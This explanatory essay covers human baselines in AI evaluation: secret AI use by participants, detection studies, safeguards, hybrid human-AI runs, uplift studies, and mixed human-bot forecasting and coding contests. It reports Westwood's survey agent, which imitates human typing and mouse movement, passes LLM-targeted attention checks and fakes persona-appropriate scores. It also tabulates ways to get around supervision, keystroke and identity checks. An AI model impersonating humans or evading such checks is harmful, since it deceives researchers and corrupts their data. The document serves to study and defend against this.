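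Secret AI use pulls the human score toward the model's score. Suppose people average 50% on a test without help and a model scores 90%. If 40% of them submit the model's answers, the recorded human average is 66%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. Evaluators who knew the share of secret users, *c*, could recover the unaided score as (66 − 90*c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). But if they knew only that *c* was between 33% and 46%, their estimate could be anywhere from 46% to 54%. The formula also assumes that people who use the model score the same as the model does alone.

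Secret AI use by participants affects more than the average human score. In simulations, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that text from language models was more uniform and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT. Secret AI use would therefore tend to make people look more alike than they are and make the confidence interval around the human score too narrow. It would also make people and models seem to share more mistakes than they do.

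### Surveys with nobody at the keyboard

An AI system can also take the whole test itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes online surveys. One part reads the page and enters the answers, and the other chooses them with a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini. Each run starts with an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income and state. The agent keeps a record of its earlier answers, pauses as if reading, moves the mouse like a person and types one key at a time, with typos and corrections.

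The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When one question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. Attention checks could even raise the share of agents in the sample, because they remove careless people and leave the agents in.

An unusually high score wouldn't necessarily expose the agent either. The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly overall, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But its score varied with the education of the person it was playing, from 30.0% for someone who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% for someone with a postgraduate degree. An agent like this could contribute plausible scores to a human baseline for any level of education.

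Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many are taking surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study that tried to count them. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that was probably not written by a human. On Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. The flagged answers were mostly poor, while three chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, concluded that the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

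Gordon works for Prolific, the recruitment platform that funded the study and built its detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, so the trial is little evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it. Participants also had high approval ratings, so a study with looser recruitment might find more AI.

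Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool. In *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which the journal PNAS rejected, Gordon and four colleagues point out in turn that Westwood withheld the agent's code. They also argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behavior over time. Westwood never tested whether the agent could do the latter. Until one side releases its software, other researchers can't properly check either claim.

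Rothschild and colleagues distinguish people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a platform. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Those respondents belong to the first group, so the figure is compatible with very few surveys being completed entirely by agents. For human baselines, people who get help are probably the bigger problem at present.

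A human field can also be correct while the rest of the record is false. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were people in other countries, some with little English, answering surveys for money. Litman also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs. If one of these people took a reading test meant for native English speakers, the "yes" in the human field would be correct, but the score would come from someone outside the intended reference population.

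### Can the answers show who wrote them?

Evaluators might hope to fill in a missing or doubtful human field from the answers. The largest test of this idea is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell the human answers from the AI ones in 72,191 tests.

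The 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task. Half of the answers came from people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Human answers that human judges identified | AI answers that human judges identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
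| Main color of an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Human judges were only slightly better than chance. Judging in a laboratory instead of online made little difference in most tasks, and practice with feedback didn't help significantly. AI experts recognized AI answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognizing human ones.

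The AI judges were mostly simple classifiers. A language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned from labeled examples which patterns were typical of people. On captions, this method identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the AI answers. On conversations, it identified 65% and 67%, although it received only single sentences and the human judges saw the whole exchange.

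Those rates are too low for correcting the labels in a database. Suppose 1,000 captions are marked as human, but AI wrote 50 of them. The caption classifier would flag about 42 of those 50, along with 266 captions that people wrote. Only about one in seven flagged captions would be AI-written, so changing every flagged label would create far more errors than it fixed.

Several answers from each evaluatee would make it much easier to tell AI systems from people. If everyone wrote 20 captions and the classifier's mistakes were independent, flagging anyone with at least 12 suspicious captions would catch nearly all the AI systems and wrongly flag about 3 in every 1,000 people. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a person with a flat, tidy style will look suspicious every time.

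The classifier also needs labeled examples from the AI systems it is meant to detect. Its accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues tested it on systems it hadn't trained on. It still beat human judges on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than them on conversations. An evaluator looking for secret AI use usually doesn't know which system to train the classifier on.

Talking to the person or model being tested gives better evidence than reading finished answers, at least with weak models. In a live version of the study, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and always identified them correctly. Judges made some mistakes when the model was Llama 3 with its safeguards off, but they improved as the conversation went on.

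Many of the study's AI systems are old, and newer ones are harder to spot. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a PNAS study from May 2026 in which judges chatted with a person and a model in separate windows. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Chatbots don't seem to be good judges either. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

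People also rely on clues that are easy to fake. In *A moral Turing test*, participants judged whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Length and typos influenced their guesses, and Westwood's agent already makes typos.

Benchmark answers usually contain even less evidence than a caption, since they may be just a letter or a number. A pattern across many questions might still look suspicious. On the Spanish medical exams, for example, every model configuration correctly answered 147 questions that most candidates got wrong, so a weak candidate who got nearly all of those right would stand out. But an outstanding candidate might also get them right, and an agent told to imitate a mediocre candidate might deliberately miss some. Evaluators may therefore have reason to investigate a record because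 of its answers, but the answers alone rarely justify changing it.

### Safeguards and what they cost participants

Watching the test is more reliable than analyzing the answers afterward. The usual safeguards all have gaps and place some burden on participants.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | How someone could get around it | Cost to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised session | Use of a phone, or help from another person | Hiding a device, especially on a video call | Travel or a fixed appointment, and the stress of being watched |
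| Screen recording | AI tools on the computer being recorded | Using a second device | Exposure of private messages and files |
| Keystroke data | Text pasted in or typed without pauses or corrections | Copying out an AI answer by hand, or simulating human typing | Possible capture of passwords, and suspicion of people who use dictation software |
| Identity checks | Duplicate, shared or purchased accounts | Passing the check, then using AI | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion of people without the right documents |

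Combining safeguards closes some of these gaps. A screen recording won't show a phone on the desk, but a supervisor might see it. Keystrokes helped Veselovsky and colleagues detect pasted text, but software such as Westwood's agent can imitate typing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, concludes that the risk is lower when researchers supervise participants or verify their identities. It adds that nobody has independently tested the platforms' own countermeasures against people trying to defeat them.

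How closely evaluators should supervise people depends on the stakes. A dozen professionals whose scores will appear in a safety report are worth watching closely, and they can be paid for the inconvenience. Recording the faces and screens of hundreds of crowdworkers who spend five minutes describing pictures would be hard to justify. Evaluators can also collect less by recording only the test window and deleting the recording once somebody has checked it.

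Evaluators can also reduce the temptation to use AI secretly. METR paid its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing quickly, and using AI would help with both. Fixed pay removes that motive, but it also weakens the incentive to try hard.

Asking people directly whether they used AI is easy and works better than one might expect, as the 34.3% who admitted it show. People are more likely to be honest if they know their answer won't affect their pay. For the same reason, evaluators shouldn't refuse to pay someone because a detector flagged their work. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of people, evaluators who rely on it would accuse 10 out of 500 honest participants of cheating. They can leave doubtful results out of the baseline and still pay participants for their time.

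### When evaluators allow AI

Some evaluators let baseliners use AI openly. An attempt in which a person works with an AI system is a hybrid run. METR allowed AI tools on RE-Bench but not on HCAST, so the HCAST times estimate how long the work takes a skilled person without AI. The RE-Bench scores show what experts could do in eight hours with the AI tools of the time. A new group with today's tools might score much higher.

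In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the person or AI system being tested has to question a simulated client to find out what a business needs, then build an AI agent for it, such as one that checks invoices or serves airline customers. The paper introduces its human baseline with the remark that non-AI baselines are rare, but the people tested could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit.

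The researchers compared them with successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working without a person.

| Agent to build | Two people with Claude Code | Their average | Opus 4.8, average of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 99%, 99% | 99% | 72% |
| Records of customer calls | 45%, 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Compliance review | 43%, 66% | 54% | 35% |
| Slides | 43%, 64% | 54% | 70% |
| Airline customer service | 56%, 68% | 62% | 61% |
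| Questions about customer data | 51%, 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Bank customer service | 9%, 21% | 15% | 9% |

Across the seven tasks, people with Claude Code averaged 58% and Opus 4.8 averaged 54%. The people could also use Opus 4.8, so the 4-point difference estimates what a person adds to the model, and it would be wrong to report it as people beating the model. The estimate is very rough, because the two people attempting the same task differed by 17 points on average.

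The scaffolds also differed, because the people had Claude Code while Opus 4.8 ran in the researchers' own software. Srivastava and colleagues found that scaffolds can affect scores as much as models do, so some of the human advantage could be due to Claude Code. They had also run Opus 4.8 in Claude Code for another analysis, and using those runs would have made the comparison closer. Counting only the model's successful attempts probably helped the model.

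The baseline is more informative about why people helped. People uncovered 83% of the client's requirements, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model at this, and 59% for Opus 4.8. A person who asks better questions could improve the result even if the AI writes all the code.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Keeping AI out of a human baseline has become difficult in software engineering. METR had this problem while measuring uplift, the improvement in people's work when they use AI. In an experiment with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues now consider it unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

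The second experiment had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. Becker and colleagues suspect that METR also discouraged people by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

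Holding back tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time on 40 of them but saves none on the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 12.5%. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably lower bounds.

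They also had trouble measuring time. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the original task took. Others changed the work, for example by writing more documentation in one condition than the other.

These problems affect anyone who wants to time people doing long software tasks without AI. A human baseline needs skilled people who will work without AI for days, though the same people don't also have to work with it. Those who agree to work without AI may be unusual, perhaps because they like it or get less out of AI than their colleagues do.

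### Unaided people or people as they now work?

*cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, argues that evaluators should largely stop looking for unaided software engineers. Engineers who depend on AI will be slower without it than engineers were before it existed, so their task completion times won't be comparable with older ones. The post compares today's engineers to steel made since the first nuclear tests, which is too radioactive for some scientific instruments. Testing people who have never used AI would avoid the problem, but they are rare and no longer typical of the profession.

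In the post's invented example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 takes 20 hours in 2026 because engineers are out of practice. If METR used times like that for its newest tasks, it would overestimate their length by a factor of 2.5. Nobody has shown that the real slowdown is close to this large. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study were unwilling to work without AI, but that doesn't prove they had become worse at working without it.

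The alternative is to measure people working with AI. An employer choosing between an engineer and an autonomous agent will normally let the engineer use AI, so an unaided engineer is the wrong comparison. The post suggests comparing a group using the current generation of AI with a group using the next, and comparing a model alone with a person using that model. If the model alone does just as well, the person adds nothing to the score. The post reports that this has happened in chess, where people working with programs beat programs alone from 2005 to 2007 but have had no advantage since 2017.

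The main argument for keeping an unaided baseline is that it stays fixed as AI improves. The scores of AI-assisted people rise whenever the AI improves, so a model could make large gains and still only match them. An unaided baseline is also the only way to find out how much AI has added in total, or whether a model has knowledge that experts lack. Many occupations also still have plenty of people who work without AI.

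Unaided and AI-assisted baselines are both worth having because they support different claims. Evaluators should preserve the unaided results they already have and collect more while they can, especially for tasks of a few hours or less. For long software tasks, reliable unaided times may soon be too hard to get. As a compromise, *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating the unaided time and measuring how long people take with the latest AI. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI. The estimated unaided time would then be the weakest part of the result.

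### A trial in which everyone used AI

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, all participants had eight hours of active working time to do the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

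People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back the work on which they expected AI to help most. Counting active human time also avoids having to decide how to count the hours when only the AI is working.

The result doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Repeating the study with each new model would give a series of speed-ups that could be multiplied, so two speed-ups of 1.8 would make about 3.2. But without an unaided group, the total still wouldn't show how much faster people had become than when they worked without AI. The pilot also used a single task, and a model that is good at speeding up scripts may help less with other research. Active human time leaves out the cost of running the AI, so a model could save an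 hour of somebody's work by using thousands of dollars of computing.

### Four entries instead of yes or no

In the AppSci-Bench and METR studies, neither "yes" nor "no" in the human field would show that both a person and an AI system were involved. A single "hybrid" entry would still be too broad, because a record should also say who was in charge. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led ones, although people worked with AI in both.

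Four entries cover the main cases. The examples use the login repair from the start.

| Type of evaluatee | Example | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | Contractor B repairs the login page with an editor and terminal | How evaluators checked that the contractor didn't use AI |
| Human with a named AI system | Contractor B asks Model M for code, edits it and decides when to submit | Model version, scaffold, and the contractor's active time |
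| AI with human help | Model M does the repair, but a person steps in when it gets stuck | Model version, scaffold, and what the person did and when |
| AI alone | Model M does the repair with no human input after the start | Model version, scaffold and token limit |

The boundary between the middle two depends on who directs the work and decides when it is finished. If a contractor reads the model's plan, rejects it and chooses another, the contractor is in charge. If the model works by itself and a person only approves its requests to install software, the run is AI with human help. Some runs will be hard to classify, and for those a short log of what the person did is more useful than arguing about the label.

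"AI alone" also needs a rule, because a person always writes the prompt and sets up the scaffold. The simplest rule is to count anything done before the run as part of the scaffold and anything done during it as human help. The exception is when a task involves questioning a client, as in AppSci-Bench. The client's answers are then part of the task, even if a real person gives them.

"Unaided" should mean without generative AI. Most programmers would accept an ordinary spelling checker or compiler, but a web search may now return an answer written by a language model. Evaluators who allow web access should say whether they blocked such answers.

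Permission to use AI and actual use belong in separate fields. A baseliner who could have used Claude Code but never opened it worked unaided, although knowing help was available may have affected how they worked. If half of a group used AI and half didn't, the group's average doesn't measure performance with AI or without it. People who choose to use AI may also differ in skill from those who don't, so comparing the two halves wouldn't show how much AI helped.

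Each entry also needs a note of how the evaluators know whether participants used AI, because a supervised session, a screen recording and a participant's word differ greatly in strength as evidence. For older records marked only "yes", results from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can usually count as unaided. Later results from unsupervised online studies should be labelled "human, AI use unknown" unless the evaluators checked.

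## What happens when people and AI systems enter the same contest?

People choose whether to enter a contest, and each entrant's rank depends on who else enters. A model can therefore rise from 20th place to 5th without improving if fifteen people who would have beaten it decide not to enter. In a baseline study, by contrast, evaluators choose who takes the test, and one person's score doesn't depend on anyone else's.

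To award prizes, a contest organizer also needs to know which entrants are human. Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, offers $5,000 in prizes for its Fall 2026 Cup, plus another $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats a guest forecaster's. To award a prize like the second one, an organizer has to decide whether bots count as part of the community. Sometimes the organizer also needs to know who built a bot. In its spring 2026 tournament for bots, Metaculus ran more than 60 bots of its own, and only outside bot makers competed for the $50,000 prize pool.

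### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting suits mixed contests because nobody knows the answers when entrants submit their forecasts. Some researchers have instead tested models on questions that were already settled and reported that the models matched the best human forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, questions those results, partly because the outcomes may have appeared in the models' training data or in web search results.

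Entrants in a forecasting contest give probabilities, for example that OpenAI will file to go public before March 15. To compare two entrants, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score:

100 × ln(*p*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities that entrants A and B gave to what happened. Suppose A gives an event an 80% chance and B gives it 70%. If it happens, A scores 13 points against B. If it doesn't, A loses 41 points, because A gave the real outcome 20% and B gave it 30%. A's bolder forecast gains points on average only if such events happen more than about 75% of the time.

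When a contest has many entrants, Metaculus uses a peer score, which is in effect an entrant's average head-to-head score against everyone else. The same forecast can therefore earn very different scores depending on what the others predicted. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens gets 34 points if all the other entrants said 50%, but loses 13 if they all said 80%.

Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total peer score, so the number of questions they answer also matters. On the spring questions that both people and bots answered, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten professionals had. It answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Ranking by total keeps someone from winning with a few lucky forecasts, but a low rank can then reflect missed questions rather than bad forecasts.

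### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between people and bots, called FutureEval. In spring 2026, the bots forecast 297 scored questions and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") forecast 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus selected the Pros for their track records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

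It picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other 198 questions. Picking them by their scores on the 99 shared questions would have included some bots that just got lucky on those questions, which would have made the team look better than it was.

Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts into one. For yes-or-no questions, it took the median probability. For multiple-choice questions, it took the median for each option and rescaled them to add up to 100%, so medians of 50%, 30% and 10% would become 56%, 33% and 11%. For questions about a number, it averaged the forecasters' probability distributions.

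The Pros and the bots worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, so they had less time but sometimes fresher news. They couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the following season. The table shows the Pros' lead in each comparison so far.

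| Season | Pros' lead, points per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The summer interval is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. That p-value means two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, and either team could really be several points better.

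The Pros' lead of 0.26 points is tiny. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, the Pros gave it about 60.2%. With the lead they had in the second quarter of 2025, the Pros would have given it 73%.

An average can also hide how often each side did better. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the average was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

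The choice of reference population matters as much for bots as for people. The bots in this comparison are only the best ten. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament into one team, it trailed the Pros by 12.08 points.

The Pros may also have had help from AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* says that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models, and cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Unless Metaculus records how much each Pro relied on AI, the comparison can't show how people would do without it.

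### How a bot could win the Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. An AI system also took second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup and FutureEval measure different things, so these results and a tie against the Pros can both be true.

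FutureEval estimates the average gap between two selected teams, while the Cup ranks individual entrants by their points on one set of questions. If 20 equally good entrants included ten bots, bots would take the top two places about 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). Two bots finishing at the top of the Cup is therefore compatible with people and bots being equally good on average.

Luck also plays a large part in the Cup's results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) notes that the Cup has only about fifty questions, and that few of the top ten from spring were in the top ten partway through the summer season. People took the top two places in spring. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first, people were second and third, and bots held five of the top ten places.

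Those standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these contests, but still describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. That seems right, because the winning bot only had to beat whoever entered, and the best human forecasters may not have entered or answered every question.

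FutureEval's ranking of individuals is closer to what the Cup measures, and people still led it in summer. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. But the difference between the two rankings isn't strong evidence of anything, because they used different questions and different people, and with hundreds of entrants, some will rank too high or too low by chance.

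Together, these results suggest that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark with a different design, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion.

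Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the top AI systems as mostly specialized systems built by start-ups, and estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Metaculus entered its own bots in the spring bot tournament, all using the same simple prompt, and the best came 18th out of 173. A contest result, like a benchmark score, reflects both the model and its scaffold.

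### Better than 97% of whom?

News about AI in contests often gives a percentile, such as "better than 97% of human competitors". One of Metaculus's bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned that description in the spring 2026 Cup by finishing 33rd among 1,130 forecasters. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those, in the bottom half. Most of the people it beat had answered too few questions to have much chance of finishing above it.

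AgentDS, a data science contest, has a similar complication because the researchers ran the AI systems after the contest had ended. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital or which insurance claims are fraudulent. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members took part. The researchers then used each AI system's results on the same challenges to work out where it would have finished.

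Three coding agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, would have come 9th (MorphMind), 10th (Claude Code) and 11th (Julius AI), well above the median team and well below the best ones. GPT-5.5, which got one try at writing a program for each challenge, would also have come 11th. Systems can share a place because the researchers inserted each one into the ranking separately.

To see what these places mean, we need the scoring rule. If *n* teams submit an answer to a challenge, the team ranked *r* gets

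(*n* + 1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

so the winner of a challenge with 20 teams gets 1 and the last team gets 0.05. A team that doesn't submit anything gets 0. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry and then averages the six industries.

A team that finished in the middle of every challenge would score slightly over 0.5. The median team scored 0.156, so many teams must have skipped a large share of the challenges. MorphMind, the best agent, scored 0.510, so it did about as well as a middling team among those that attempted each challenge. It placed 9th largely because it attempted every challenge. Claude Code scored 0.458. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.183, which was also above the median team.

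This makes the agents look weaker than "9th out of 29" suggests, but the conditions favored the teams. Each agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days and could submit up to 100 answers to each challenge. Luo and colleagues had also designed the challenges so that standard methods would do poorly without knowledge of the industry. We can't tell from the experiment whether an agent with more time would have done much better or just kept refining a standard method that didn't fit the problem.

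The human teams could use any AI tools they liked, and several described using coding agents under close human direction. Some had started with fully autonomous agents and given up on them. The best team's score of 0.860 therefore shows what people can achieve with AI. A record of that score should list the team as "human with AI", or as "human with AI use unknown" if nobody asked whether it used AI.

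Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. Their results support the comparison with AI alone, since the best teams were far ahead of the agents, though the teams also had far more time. The results can't show that people with AI outperform people alone, because there was no group of teams that had agreed not to use AI.

### Ratings and separate pools

A ranking covers one contest. Chess players want a number that carries over from one event to the next, and the usual method is the Elo rating. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

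*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets how fast ratings move. A player rated 2000 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1800. If *K* is 20, a win adds about 5 points and a loss costs about 15.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so, as in item response theory, the scale has no natural zero. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool, which is a group of players connected by games.

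People and chess engines mostly play in separate pools. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against other people, while engine enthusiasts keep lists that rate programs on their games against other programs. An engine rated 2500 on such a list and a grandmaster rated 2500 by FIDE may not be equally strong, because the rating formula doesn't link the two scales.

Games between the pools can link their rating scales. Suppose an engine rated 1900 among engines plays 100 games against people rated 1900 among people and scores 91 points. Under the formula, a 91% score means the engine is about 400 points stronger than its opponents (400 × log₁₀(0.91 ÷ 0.09)), so its rating on the human scale is about 2300. We would add the same 400 points to the other engines' ratings to convert them.

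That conversion assumes that the gaps between engines are the same when they play people as when they play each other. One engine might beat another by exploiting a weakness that no person could exploit, and the gap between them would then shrink or vanish against human opponents. Linking also works badly when one side nearly always wins. A score of 99% implies a gap of about 800 points and a perfect score implies an infinite one, so a single draw can change the estimate enormously. Today's best engines are so far ahead of people that ordinary games provide little information about the size of the gap.

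### Declaring an AI entrant

On Lichess, a free chess site, programs play openly through accounts with the title "BOT" beside their names, so everyone can tell these accounts from the ones meant for people. An operator can convert an account to a bot account only if it has never played a game, and can't convert it back, so ratings can't pass between people and programs. Bots get games by challenge instead of through the automatic pairing that people use, so someone who asks the site for an opponent shouldn't be paired with a declared program.

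People can play rated games against these bots, which partly links the two pools, but they choose which bots to challenge, and some may pick the ones whose weaknesses they know. The title also identifies the account rather than the program. If the operator installs a stronger engine, the account keeps its old rating until new games correct it. Metaculus has the same problem in its bot tournaments, where makers can switch to a newer model mid-season.

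Codeforces holds online programming contests and rates entrants in a similar way to chess players. In September 2024 it banned contestants from using AI to solve the problems, though they could still use it to translate a problem statement or complete minor bits of code. Rated contests have a particular reason for such a rule, because ratings are relative and someone who secretly uses AI gains points at the expense of everyone who doesn't. How well the rule works depends on the organizer's ability to catch people who break it, which is limited when they compete from home.

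AtCoder, a Japanese organizer of programming contests, let an OpenAI model compete openly against the human finalists in the optimization event at its world finals in July 2025. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won, and the model came second. Because everyone knew which entrant was the model, the result was easy to interpret, and AtCoder could name both the best human and the best overall entrant.

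An organizer who wants both answers can publish a combined ranking for comparison and a human one for prizes. Four questions on the entry form would make the combined ranking much easier to interpret:

- Who decides what to submit, a person or an AI system? In AgentDS, the answer separates the teams from the agents, even though both used AI.
- Which model and scaffold does the entrant use, and did they change during the contest? Without the dates of any changes, a season's score may mix the results of two different systems.
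- How many other entries come from the same people? Preseen had two bots in the spring tournament, and a developer with ten similar entries has more chances of a lucky first place than a person with one.
- If the entrant is a person, did they use AI, and for what? A contest that allows AI can simply ask, since nobody has to admit to breaking a rule.
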